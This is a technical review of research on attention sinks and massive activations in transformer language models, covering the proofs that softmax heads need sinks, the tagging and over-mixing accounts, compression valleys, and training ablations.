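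The theorem also permits a head that gives the start marker only moderate attention, provided that β exactly cancels what the text adds. But the simplified model assumes the same character counts M_k at every position. In real sequences the counts vary and no fixed β can cancel them all, which is probably why trained models end up with large scores instead.

Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The model then learned the task within 200 steps without forming a sink or a drain, which agrees with the sigmoid experiments of Gu and colleagues. In three-layer models trained with Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, the length of the peak grew in proportion to training time. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the peaks disappeared but the sinks remained.

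The researchers also examined saved versions of a large open research model, OLMo 7B, from training steps 500 to 449,000. In one late layer, attention to the first token and the full stops, averaged over all heads, quickly rose to between 90 and 100 per cent. The values of these tokens shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and the first token's hidden state lengthened steadily. These results match the small task, but they come from a single prompt of two short sentences. The logarithmic growth of the score is less certain, because the paper's text describes it as approximately logarithmic while its summary table marks it as inconclusive for large models.

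The researchers also confirmed a further prediction in OLMo. When they appended 128 different tokens to the prompt in turn, each sink's score was nearly the same whichever token was attending. If this is true of a head in general, the sink's score works like a fixed threshold, and the head behaves much like a switch even though softmax is smooth. Suppose the sink scores 8 and only one other token scores high enough to matter. That token gets about 2 per cent of the attention if it scores 4, and about 98 per cent if it scores 12.

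### A proof that softmax can require a sink

The training experiments don't show whether a softmax model could do the same job without a sink. Ran-Milo proves that, for one task, a one-layer softmax model with a single head can't.

Each input is a start marker followed by other tokens, one of which is a trigger. Three channels mark each token as a start marker, a trigger or an ordinary token. The remaining channels (at least two) hold random content, except in the start marker, which has none. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens from the first one after the start marker through the trigger. Everywhere else, it must output zero. For a start marker followed by p, q, the trigger r and then s, the correct output is (p + q + r)/3 at r and zero at the other four positions.

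The model consists of one softmax attention head, with no feed-forward block and no residual connection. Its error is the largest distance between the correct output and the model's output at any position of any possible input. The theorem states that for every ε > 0 and δ > 0 there is an η > 0 such that, if the error is at most η, then with probability at least 1 − δ

a(i,1) ≥ 1 − ε

at every position i other than the trigger. (The value of η also depends on the length of the input, the number of channels and the distribution of the content.) As the error approaches zero, the start marker must take practically all the attention wherever the model should output nothing.

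The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction. Let V be the head's value matrix combined with its output matrix.

1. If the claim is false, then however small the error, some non-trigger position gives at least a fixed weight γ to some token h other than the start marker, with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero.
2. The output at that position has to be nearly zero. Adding tokens to a text can only lower the softmax weights of those already there. Ran-Milo uses this to reduce the problem to very short texts, and shows that the contribution of h must be tiny by itself, of order η.
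3. Since the weight of h is at least γ, the vector V·x(h) has a length of order η/γ at most. The matrix V therefore almost erases a whole set of possible tokens.
4. The content varies continuously, so this set contains two tokens z and z′ that differ by a fixed amount in one content channel and agree in all the others.
5. Put each of them between a start marker and the same trigger t. The correct outputs at the trigger are (z + t)/2 and (z′ + t)/2, which differ by (z − z′)/2. But V almost erases z and z′, and the start marker also adds almost nothing, so both of the model's outputs are close to multiples of the single vector V·t.
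6. With two or more content channels, the channel in which z and z′ differ can be chosen so that part of their difference lies outside the direction of V·t. The model can't reproduce that part, so its error can't approach zero.

The same matrix V applies at every position, so if it erased content to produce zeros at ordinary tokens, there would be nothing left to average at the trigger. The attention weights must therefore produce the zeros. Because the weights add up to one, at ordinary tokens they must all fall on the one token without content.

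With ReLU, the weights can all be zero. Ran-Milo gives an explicit solution in which

a(t,s) = max(0, z(t,s)) / (t − 1)

for every token after the start marker. The score is 1 if t is the trigger and s is any token but the start marker, and 0 otherwise. A trigger at position j then gives a weight of 1/(j − 1) to each of the j − 1 tokens that it should average, and every other token gives no attention to anything. The error is exactly zero and the start marker is never used. The division is needed because ReLU would otherwise produce a sum instead of an average.

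Trained models behaved as the theorems predict. On sequences of 16 tokens, a one-layer softmax model put nearly all of its attention on the start marker at non-trigger positions. This varied negligibly across 1,000 test inputs, all with the trigger at position 8. A ReLU model was about as accurate but gave the start marker almost no attention.

### What the theorem leaves open

The result is much weaker for models with several layers. If the error is small enough and the trigger is at position 3 or later, with high probability at least one layer has a sink of strength 1 − ε for at least one position other than the start marker and the trigger. The theorem doesn't identify which layer or position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer gave almost no attention to the start marker, while other heads had clear sinks.

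The stacked layers in this theorem contain one head each, again without feed-forward blocks or residual connections. Real transformers have multiple heads per layer and both of these components, and extra heads alone are enough to change the result. Suppose two heads have combined matrices V and −V, where V erases the start marker and leaves other tokens unchanged. At non-trigger positions, both heads spread their attention evenly over the text, so their outputs cancel. At the trigger, the first head supplies the average, while the second attends only to the start marker and adds nothing. This pair can solve the task to any desired accuracy with no sink at any non-trigger position, though it still needs the start marker at the trigger.

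Training doesn't seem to favor such solutions. In Ran-Milo's two-layer model with two heads per layer, which did have residual connections, all four heads developed strong sinks. The necessity result is therefore best read as explaining why a single head can't be silent without a sink. Whether a whole model needs silent heads depends on what predicting text requires. The Gemma and Llama heads suggest that conditional tasks of this kind occur in practice.

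The theorem also gives no estimate of η, so it doesn't establish how strong a sink must be in a model that tolerates moderate errors. It doesn't explain massive activations either, because the input already identifies the start marker in a separate channel. Ran-Milo states that the argument works for any attention formula in which the weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount and an extra token never raises the weights of the others. This excludes a sigmoid without normalisation and a gate that can switch off a head's output. Ran-Milo infers that penalising attention to the first token could make a model recreate the sink at another position, head or layer.

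### Sinks as tags

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) argue in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* that some sinks pass information on, through a mechanism they call "catch, tag, release". A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, and the head adds the sink's value to all of them as a common tag. Later layers use the tag to find the group again. They point out that if sinks only absorbed unused attention, a model would not need several of them, or sinks whose position depends on the text.

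Their observations come mainly from Phi-3 Medium, an open model from Microsoft. In one early head, two tokens acted as sinks for different parts of a prompt. The sinks had an extreme value in one channel, and the head copied it to the tokens that attended to them. The researchers reduced the head's outputs to two or three dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. The tokens grouped by the sink they attended to. Similar groups appeared in the seventeenth layer.

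If many tokens put most of their weight on the same vector, their outputs must be similar, so the first grouping follows almost automatically from the attention pattern. The second grouping shows either that the difference survives into later layers or that something else separates the groups there. The groups were consecutive stretches of text, so they could differ for other reasons, such as topic or position. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has used the tags, but the grouping shows only that the tags may still be present.

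Their interventions rely on pruning, which compresses a model by setting many of its weights to zero. They compared three methods, each compressing Phi-3 Medium by 50 per cent. OATS, which two of the researchers had developed, stores each weight matrix as a sparse matrix plus a low-rank one, which is built from only a few directions. Wanda and SparseGPT keep only a sparse matrix. In one second-layer head, sinks survived compression with OATS but disappeared when the researchers removed the low-rank part of its attention matrices. In a head of a much later layer, OATS preserved a sink that Wanda and SparseGPT lost.

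They then tested the compressed models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, with zero to five solved examples in the prompt. Without examples, the three models did about equally well. As the number of examples grew, the OATS model did better than the other two, and the SparseGPT model didn't improve. Zhang and colleagues reason that tags separate one example from the next, and that a model that has lost its sinks therefore can't learn from examples in the prompt.

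This evidence is indirect, because the three methods change billions of weights in different ways and the low-rank part of a matrix does more than produce sinks. Any damage to the model's ability to compare distant parts of a prompt could give the same test results. A more direct test would remove only the tag's direction from the hidden states, without changing the weights, and check whether later heads still find the right group.

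### How a tag could work

Zhang and colleagues also constructed a two-layer model that uses a tag to average all the numbers after a separator. It represents a number x as the vector (x, −1) and the separator as (0, −s), where s is large. In the first layer, the attention score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors, which is s for a number and the separator but only xy + 1 for two numbers x and y. Numbers after the separator therefore attend almost entirely to it, while the causal mask prevents earlier numbers from attending to it.

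The first layer's value matrix discards the first entry of a vector and reverses the sign of the second, so the separator's value is (0, s). Adding this to a later number turns (x, −1) into roughly (x, s − 1). For an earlier number, the layer adds an average of values that are all (0, 1), which gives (x, 0). The separator attends to itself and ends up at about (0, 0). After this layer, only the numbers that follow the separator have a large second entry. Attention scores in the second layer depend on the second entries, so the last token attends almost equally to all these numbers and outputs the average of their first entries.

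For the sequence 0.5, 0.3, separator, 0.2, 0.4, with s = 10, the second entries after the first layer are about 0, 0, 0, 9 and 9. If the second layer's score is the product of two second entries, it is about 81 for each of the last two tokens and 0 for the others. The output is 0.299, compared with a true average of 0.3, and the error disappears as s grows.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the mechanism is sufficient for averaging, although they say they have proved it necessary. They show that particular weights solve the task, which leaves open whether other solutions exist. Ran-Milo's result is a necessity theorem, because it covers every one-layer softmax model with a small enough error.

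*Attention Sinks*, a version revised later in 2025, adds experiments with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal vectors. In these experiments, tags carried meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the tag, but showing that the model relies on it would require changing the tag and seeing the answer change. The revision also extends the account to reasoning models and to models that normalise queries and keys.

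### Whether the two views conflict

A dormant head needs a sink with a short value vector, while a tag needs one long enough for later layers to detect. In the constructed model, the separator's value vector has length s, which must be large. The same sink therefore can't serve both purposes well for the same head, but a model could use both kinds of sink.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier explanations are right about the first token, and that tagging describes sinks that appear later and depend on the text. The causal mask supports this division. It prevents the first token from attending to later ones, so the token's value in a given head is the same in every text that opens with it. Only the amount of attention it receives can vary, depending on the content of the attending token and of the other tokens that token can attend to. The first token could therefore help to tag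 later tokens, but it can't carry information about whether a later statement is true. A full stop at the end of the statement could, because it can attend to the words before it.

Massive activations limit this possibility. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop or line break has the same spikes as the first token, so blocks in the middle of the network read nearly the same vector from both. Such a sink can carry little information about its sentence, and two of them would give their groups nearly identical tags. If a sink does carry information that depends on the text, it probably has no dominant spike at the depth where heads read it, or has one there in different channels.

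A sink that appears late in a sequence isn't necessarily a tag carrying information about nearby text. The secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues found in long chains of reasoning have hidden states that point in almost the same direction as the first token's, so their value vectors should be nearly the same too. That fits a dormant head better than one that passes on information about nearby text. Some extra sinks may also be by-products with no purpose of their own, since full stops can acquire spikes through the same feed-forward block that acts on the first token.

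Some sinks do seem to have long value vectors. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* presents a classifier that detects a model's false statements from its attention to sinks. The classifier relies mostly on sinks with long value vectors, even though its only input is attention weights. This suggests that those sinks affect the computation, or at least accompany computations that go wrong, but it doesn't show that they carry tags. A direct comparison would measure, in one model, how long each sink's value vector is after the output matrix, how much that vector varies between texts, and how later heads change when it is replaced with its average.

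### Idle heads and small steady increments

A head that is idle on most inputs contributes only occasionally, so its average contribution can be small even though it doesn't add small steady increments. Suppose one head adds a vector of length 1 at every twentieth token and nothing in between, while another adds a vector of length 0.05 at every token. Their average lengths are equal, so a statistical account of what layers do on average could describe both. The mechanistic account, in which contributions are small and steady, fits only the second. The Llama 2 head resembles the first, since removing it does considerable damage on code and almost none on Wikipedia.

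One could reply that all heads follow the same rule, which is to gather content if some token scores higher than the sink and otherwise do nothing, and that they differ only in what activates them. This would preserve the mechanistic version's claim that components do the same kind of work, but not its claim that they do it gradually. The reply also applies only to heads that switch. A head that attends to the first token on every kind of text tested might always be dormant, or it might become active only on rare text, and attention averages can't show which. Guo and colleagues' method of removing a head and comparing the loss across kinds of text could, if the tests included text that activates the head.

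Tags also depart from gradual refinement because they needn't improve the prediction when a head writes them. In the version of iterative inference that Jastrzębski and colleagues formalised, each block lowers the loss that the final classifier would produce from the current hidden state. A tag written in an early layer needn't lower that loss, because it becomes useful only when a later head reads it. The additive account still covers the tag, which the head may write in a small step as an address for later use.

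## Sinks and massive activations as limits on mixing between tokens

A head that attends to a sink with a short value vector adds almost nothing to the residual stream. It also keeps the content of other tokens out of the token it updates, and some researchers think this is why sinks exist. In their view, a deep network that moved information between tokens at every opportunity would soon make all the tokens alike, and sinks slow this down.

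### Why repeated averaging makes tokens alike

An attention head outputs a weighted average, and repeated averaging removes differences between tokens. Suppose three tokens hold the numbers 0, 6 and 12, and at each step every token replaces its number with the unweighted average of its own number and all earlier ones. After one step the numbers are 0, 3 and 6, and after two they are 0, 1.5 and 3. After ten they are 0, 0.006 and 0.012. The first token never changes, because it has nothing earlier to attend to, so the others converge on its value.

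Researchers call this over-mixing, over-smoothing or rank collapse. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), attention alone always leads to it, exponentially fast, if all the other tokens can attend to one token, directly or through intermediaries. The first token always meets this condition under a causal mask. Softmax worsens the collapse by giving every visible token some weight, while sparse attention, residual connections and normalisation slow it.

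A sink limits mixing only because of the residual connection. The head adds its output to the token's hidden state, and that output is close to zero when the token attends to the sink, so the token changes little. If the output replaced the hidden state instead, full attention to the first token would make all tokens identical in a single step.

### The effect of changing one word

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks form as a defence against over-mixing. They measure mixing by how much the hidden state of token j after L layers responds to a small change in the initial vector of token i. Their theorem gives an upper bound:

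‖∂h_j(L) / ∂h_i(0)‖ ≤ C^L · Σ_paths ā_L · ā_(L−1) · … · ā_1

with ā(j,k) = Σ_n a_n(j,k) + δ(j,k)

A path is a chain of tokens, one per layer, that leads from i to j. The sum in ā runs over the heads. δ is 1 if j and k are the same token and 0 otherwise, and it represents the residual connection. C bounds how much any layer's weights can stretch a vector.

Each head's attention weights sum to one, so with H heads per layer, the weights of all paths that reach a token over L layers add up to (H + 1)^L. If every head puts a share s of its attention on the first token as a sink, the paths from all other tokens together add up to only (H(1 − s) + 1)^L. With 32 heads and s = 0.9, this total grows by a factor of 4.2 per layer instead of 33.

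Since (H + 1)^L grows with both depth and the number of heads, Barbero and colleagues expect stronger sinks in larger models. They also expect stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts. Text length doesn't appear in (H + 1)^L, so this second prediction rests on a separate result, that softmax spreads attention more evenly over longer texts when the scores are bounded. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a word changes them too, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller response to that change.

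To test the idea, the researchers gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare, changed "greatest" to "best", which kept the number of tokens the same, and measured how far the hidden states moved. Without the start marker, the other tokens' hidden states moved much more than with it, and the attention of four sample heads became much more even.

The Gemma experiment tests only one edit to one paragraph, and some of the effect follows from softmax alone, since removing a sink raises all the other attention weights. Removing the marker can also break a model. When Barbero and colleagues removed it from small models they had trained with a fixed start marker, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. The Gemma experiment therefore supports the claim that the marker limits how much tokens influence one another in a trained model, but it can't show that training produced the sink for that purpose.

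Influence is also different from similarity, since tokens that have fully converged hardly respond to one another's starting values. In the averaging example, raising the second token's number from 6 to 7 changes the third token's by 0.33 after one step but by only 0.002 after ten. A second test addresses the claim more directly. When Gemma 7B had to add up lists of numbers, the hidden states in its last layer were further from their average with the marker than without it, and the difference grew with the length of the list. But the measure sums squared distances over tokens, so a single unusual hidden state, such as the marker's own, could account for part of the difference.

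### Larger models and longer training texts

Barbero and colleagues measured sinks in the Llama 3.1 family on the first 64 tokens of 170 texts, with a strict threshold of 0.8.

| Model | Layers | Heads in total | Sink heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% |

The trend fits the prediction, but depth and the number of heads per layer rise together in this family, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

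Their comparison of training lengths was better controlled. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each and varied only the length of the training texts. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks. Models trained on longer texts had many more, though the share eventually levelled off as length increased. The validation losses were comparable. They tested every model on the same short texts, so the difference in sinks must come from training.

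This is the best evidence for the over-mixing account, but sinks don't always require long texts. Ran-Milo's small models formed strong sinks on sequences of 16 tokens, where the task required a head to output nothing. A language model trained on short texts may have fewer heads that need to output nothing, or its heads may do so in some other way.

Barbero and colleagues varied the start marker and the attention mask in another set of models, all trained on 30 billion tokens in chunks of 2,048. A chunk usually contains several documents, and some of the models could attend only within the current document. The sink ratios below are for the first token, with the usual threshold of 0.3.

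| Training | First token at test | Sink ratio | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No start marker | Ordinary token | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Marker always first in the chunk | Marker | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Marker always first in the chunk | Ordinary token | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Attention within documents, no marker | Ordinary token | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| Attention within documents, marker before each | Marker | 83.33% | 2.67 |

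Barbero and colleagues conclude that a sink seems bound to form at the first token however they pack the data. The ratio in the table is also only loosely related to performance. Apart from the model that lost its marker, the ratio ranges from 28 to 91 per cent while the loss barely changes. If models of this size need to limit mixing, the share of heads with a sink on the first token is a poor measure of how much they limit it. Some heads may use later tokens as sinks, which this measure misses, and others may limit mixing without a sink.

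### Other ways to keep tokens apart

Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, tested the premise that dense attention makes tokens more alike. They analysed a single attention step whose weights lie somewhere between two extremes:

(1 − λ) · I + λ · A

At λ = 0 every token attends only to itself, and at λ = 1 it attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens. Whether a higher λ makes tokens more alike depends on W, the head's combined value and output matrix. If W reverses the sign of its input, for instance, the head subtracts a fraction of the average from every token, which makes the tokens less alike by removing part of what they have in common. So in principle a model could attend evenly everywhere and still keep its tokens distinct.

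In trained models, denser attention rarely seems to make tokens less alike. In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT-2 XL and Mistral 7B, about half of the heads met a condition under which it makes tokens more alike, and only a few met the condition under which it makes them less alike. When Súkeník and colleagues replaced the attention weights in Llama 3 8B with uniform ones, the average cosine similarity between tokens rose significantly. But training had fitted the matrices W to sparse attention. A model that attended uniformly from the start of training might learn different matrices, so the experiment doesn't establish that sparse attention is necessary.

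A head can also avoid mixing by letting each token attend to itself. Súkeník and colleagues found that 9.5 per cent of heads in Gemma 7B put at least 40 per cent of their attention on the attending token, but only 0.6 per cent did in Llama 3.1 8B. Such heads prevent over-mixing as effectively as heads with sinks, so the need to prevent it can't by itself explain why sinks are so much more common.

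Their explanation is that sinks need smaller weights. If n tokens have vectors at right angles to one another, the matrix that compares queries with keys needs only one direction to make them all attend to the first token. The sum of its singular values is then κ√n, where κ sets how sharply the head attends. Matching every token with its own key takes n directions, and the sum is κn. For 1,024 tokens, the sums are 32κ and 1,024κ. Weight decay should therefore favour the sink, and by a wider margin for longer texts. That would also produce the trend Barbero and colleagues found with training length, even if the need to limit mixing did not grow.

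Evidence from outside language supports the same conclusion. Bismuth (2026), in *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, studied GRIT, a transformer that predicts properties of molecules and treats each atom as a token. In the layer with the most sinks, only 9 per cent of heads shared one. When Bismuth trained GRIT on larger molecules, sinks became rarer, falling from 24 per cent among the smallest quarter of the graphs to 4.5 per cent among the largest, whereas the trend in language models is the reverse. GRIT computes attention scores with a formula that hardly depends on the length of a hidden state. Replacing that formula with the ordinary dot product of query and key raised the share of heads with a common sink from 9 to 68 per cent on the same molecules.

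How a model computes its scores can therefore determine whether sinks form, regardless of the pressure from over-mixing. This result doesn't refute Barbero and colleagues, because Bismuth's ten-layer models showed little over-smoothing.

### Compression in the middle layers

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, extend the argument to massive activations. They stack the hidden states of a text's tokens as the rows of a matrix X and compute its singular values σ_j, whose squares measure how much of the matrix's total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. They then take the entropy of the shares:

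H(X) = −Σ_j p_j log p_j, with p_j = σ_j² / Σ_k σ_k²

The entropy is zero if everything lies along one direction and reaches its maximum, log r, if r directions have equal shares. Earlier work found that this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers of language models and rises again towards the final layers, a pattern known as a compression valley.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models: Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. The entropy dropped where the start marker's hidden state became extremely long relative to those of other tokens, and the share of sink heads rose at about the same depth. In Pythia, all three patterns appeared together after roughly 1,000 training steps. They saw the same alignment in models of 70 to 120 billion parameters, but tested those on only one problem.

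Their theorem explains the drop in entropy. Let M be the squared length of the marker's hidden state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the share of R that lies along the marker's direction. Projecting every row onto that direction gives

σ_1² ≥ M + αR

so the first direction holds at least p = (M + αR)/(M + R) of the total. The entropy can then be no higher than

H(X) ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

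where r is the number of non-zero singular values. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured entropy practically coincided with this limit.

The bound depends very little on the ordinary tokens. In an invented example, 99 tokens have squared length 1 and one has squared length 1,000,000. Even if α is zero, the first direction holds at least 1,000,000/1,000,099 of the total, or 99.99 per cent. The entropy is about 0.0021 bits if the 99 ordinary tokens are all at right angles to one another, and so as different as they can be, and about 0.0015 bits if they are identical. Without the longest token, these entropies would be 6.6 bits and zero. When that token is included, the entropy therefore gives almost no indication of whether the other tokens have kept their differences.

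Near-zero entropy therefore reflects the long row and gives almost no information about the other 99. The theorem doesn't support the interpretation in *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) that near-zero entropy is a sign that the token representations have collapsed into a low-rank subspace. Later blocks also don't read X itself, because RMSNorm rescales each token separately. After normalisation, the long row in the example accounts for one hundredth of the total squared length, the same as any other row.

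The paper's correlations need the same care. From layer to layer, changes in the marker's length correlate at −0.9 with changes in entropy, but a strong relation between these two is almost a mathematical necessity. Only the correlation between changes in length and changes in the share of sink heads tests the mechanism, and it is weaker, at 0.58.

### What happens without the spike

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also removed the spike in Llama 3 8B by deleting only the first layer's feed-forward output for the start marker. The marker's hidden state was then at most twice as long as the others. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the share of sink heads, normally between 85 and 100 per cent, fell to zero. In Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M, the spike forms in several stages, and the compression disappeared only after the researchers removed every stage.

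Most of the compression in Llama 3 8B therefore came from the marker's row. How much the ordinary tokens contribute is less certain, partly because the units are unclear. The plots show normalised entropy, which usually runs from 0 to 1, while the text gives the values in bits. A value of 0.5 would mean that the hidden states still use many directions if it is normalised, but that one direction still dominates even without the spike if it is in bits. For example, two directions holding 89 and 11 per cent of the total would give an entropy of about 0.5 bits.

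Removing the spike also removes the sinks, which changes how the ordinary tokens mix, so the edited model isn't reliable evidence about the tokens in the intact one. A better test would be to keep the model intact, leave the marker's row out of X and recompute the entropy.

Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states provide indirect evidence. They were most accurate at 25 to 75 per cent of the model's depth, the same layers where the entropy was low. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret this accuracy as a benefit of compression. It also shows that the ordinary tokens had not collapsed into near-copies of one another, because that would have left little to classify.

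The loss of sinks matters more for the over-mixing account, because it links a single feed-forward output to attention throughout the network. The link isn't universal, since sinks survived the loss of compression in some models described in the paper. The edit may also have removed more than the spike. Oh and colleagues located the decisive weights of Llama 3 8B in the second layer, so deleting the first layer's output probably works by removing the pattern that triggers those weights.

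### Mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use these results to derive a three-phase theory, one of several that divide a model's depth into stages. In the first phase, which covers at most the first fifth of the network, heads spread their attention broadly, which mixes context into each token. In the second, the massive activation appears and sinks dominate, which limits mixing until about 85 per cent of the depth. In the third, the hidden states of ordinary tokens grow, so that the marker's hidden state goes from more than a thousand times as long as theirs to less than ten times. Many heads now attend to the current or the previous token, which the researchers interpret as refining the prediction.

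The boundary between the first two phases is the best supported. The researchers measured how evenly each token distributes its attention, and the score fell abruptly from 0.7–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers. In some models the mixing phase lasted only one layer. The strength of the sinks in the middle layers varied between prompts, but the early mixing hardly changed.

The second phase, which they call "halted mixing", is better described as selective mixing. A low score indicates that attention is concentrated, but a head that attends to the previous token moves information and still scores as low as one that attends to a sink. Some heads in the middle of the network also become active for certain kinds of text, as Guo and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B.

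The details also differ between models. Gemma 7B starts with long hidden states for all tokens and then shortens the ordinary ones, so the marker stands out without growing. In Bloom 1.7B, the only one of the six without rotary position encoding, attention spreads out again in the last phase. Gemma's behavior is compatible with a theory of phases marked by relative length, but Bloom's result suggests that the return to narrow, position-based attention depends on the architecture.

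### Separate parts for sinks and spikes

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues treat sinks and compression as two effects of massive activations. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that sinks limit mixing among the ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens.

The first half restates the effect that Barbero and colleagues describe. The second half makes sense because normalisation makes spike tokens nearly identical, so they pass little of their own content to other tokens. The spike also limits how much other tokens can affect the spike token, since a head's output barely changes the direction of such a long hidden state. The causal mask already stops the first token from receiving information from other tokens.

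If the spike serves to keep the sink token from adding unwanted content to other tokens, a model that prevents this in some other way shouldn't need the spike. In the ICML paper, removing the sink token's value vector brought the sinks back while massive activations were entirely suppressed. This agrees with the artificial-key experiments of Gu and colleagues, in which heads attended less to the key when its value was large. Both results suggest that a sink depends more on a harmless value vector than on an extreme hidden state.

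This fits badly with the claim that massive activations cause sinks, but it is compatible with the ablation in Llama 3 8B. That ablation removed the spike but not the value vector, so attention to the marker may have become harmful, or the marker may have lost the constant key that attracted attention. The ICML paper's theory is also meant to explain why gates, learned keys and values, and some normalisation layers can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks.

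### A local control on how fast tokens integrate information

The over-mixing account changes how sinks and spikes bear on a uniform description of the network. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight a, and the first token's value is close to zero. Its output for token t is then

o(t) ≈ (1 − a) · m(t)

where m(t) is the average of the other tokens' values, weighted by their relative attention. The factor 1 − a works as a rate. If a rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between one layer and the next, the rate falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and each ordinary token takes in a ninth as much from the rest of the text.

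The same formula describes a head that gathers content and a head that is nearly idle, but the two differ in the value of a. When a depends on a spike, a feed-forward block that acts on one token in an early layer helps set the mixing rate for thousands of heads that act on all the others. The block still does a different job from its neighbours, so the mechanistic version of a uniform account fails as before. But an account of how ordinary tokens integrate information can't exclude the block as an anomaly, because its abrupt action is part of the reason those tokens change slowly and steadily in the middle layers. They would mix much faster without it.

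A statistical account could include this control as a variable. The rate of mixing would depend on the state of the residual stream, which contains the spike, and would drop suddenly when the spike appears. A single general law would cover mixing before and after the drop, much as one equation can describe the flow through a pipe before and after someone turns the tap.

A sink with a short value vector necessarily limits mixing between tokens, but we don't yet know whether models form sinks because they need that limit. The sigmoid models of Gu and colleagues could be used to test this, because their heads can limit mixing without a sink. If ordinary tokens in those models are as distinct from one another as they are in softmax models, then models probably need to limit mixing in general, and softmax models do it with sinks because their attention weights must add up to one.

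## Training models that have one phenomenon without the other

Editing a finished model can show that it relies on its sinks or massive activations, but not what it would have learned under a different design. To find that out, Sun and colleagues trained about forty variants of one model for *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. Their baseline was a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters and a training budget of 100 billion tokens of web text. They measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts with the usual threshold of 0.3, but counted a head if any token in the first half of the text passed it. These are the variants that matter most here:

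| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Ungated feed-forward blocks (GELU) | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Linear feed-forward blocks | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
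| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Input-dependent gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Constant gate per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Heads of dimension 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Loss on positions 1,024 to 4,096 only | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss on positions 1,024 to 5,120 only | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| Loss on positions 2,048 to 4,096 only | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

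Sun and colleagues report no repeated runs, so small differences between rows may be noise. The three baseline runs in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* showed that sinks can vary a lot with the random seed, at least in small models. Sun and colleagues' training budget is also uncertain, because their list of settings gives 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which is 10 billion tokens, not 100 billion.

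Sinks and spikes can change in opposite directions even when the architecture stays the same. Doubling the training data strengthened the sinks and halved the largest activation, while removing weight decay weakened the sinks and increased the largest activation. Sun and colleagues suggest that the sink ratio indicates how well training has gone, because poorly chosen learning rates lowered it. The ratio is a loose indicator at best, since three of their runs ended with the same perplexity, 10.7, but had sink ratios of 20.9, 31.8 and 56.8 per cent.

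### Sinks without spikes

Sandwich norm adds a second RMSNorm to each block to rescale the block's output before it joins the residual stream. With 4,096 channels, no entry of the rescaled output can exceed 64 times its learned weight, so a block can add a value in the thousands to one channel only if training makes that channel's weight very large. With sandwich norm, the largest activation fell to 520, but the sink ratio hardly changed.

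In another variant, Sun and colleagues kept output normalisation but, on the input side, normalised only the queries and keys. The largest activation was 92 and the sink ratio was 42.0 per cent. They take this to confirm that models produce spikes mainly to influence queries and keys. However, a spike in this variant would enter the values at its full size, which is a separate reason why training might not produce one.

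DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that acts on each channel by itself:

DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

where α, β and γ are learned. Since tanh never exceeds 1, an entry of 1,000 comes out no larger than γ + β and leaves the other entries as they were. A spike therefore can't turn the whole vector into a near-constant, which is what makes it useful for a sink in a standard model. The largest activation fell to 153, yet the sink ratio rose to 61.0 per cent. The heads still used the first token, though Sun and colleagues didn't determine how they recognised it. The first token differs from others in several ways that don't depend on a spike, such as the length of its attention output, which Peng and colleagues measured.

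These runs are good evidence that a softmax model can form sinks without very large spikes, but they don't show that the spikes are gone in every case. Values of 520 and 153 exceed 100, the minimum that Sun, Chen and colleagues set for a massive activation. The other half of their criterion can't be checked because the results don't include the median it requires.

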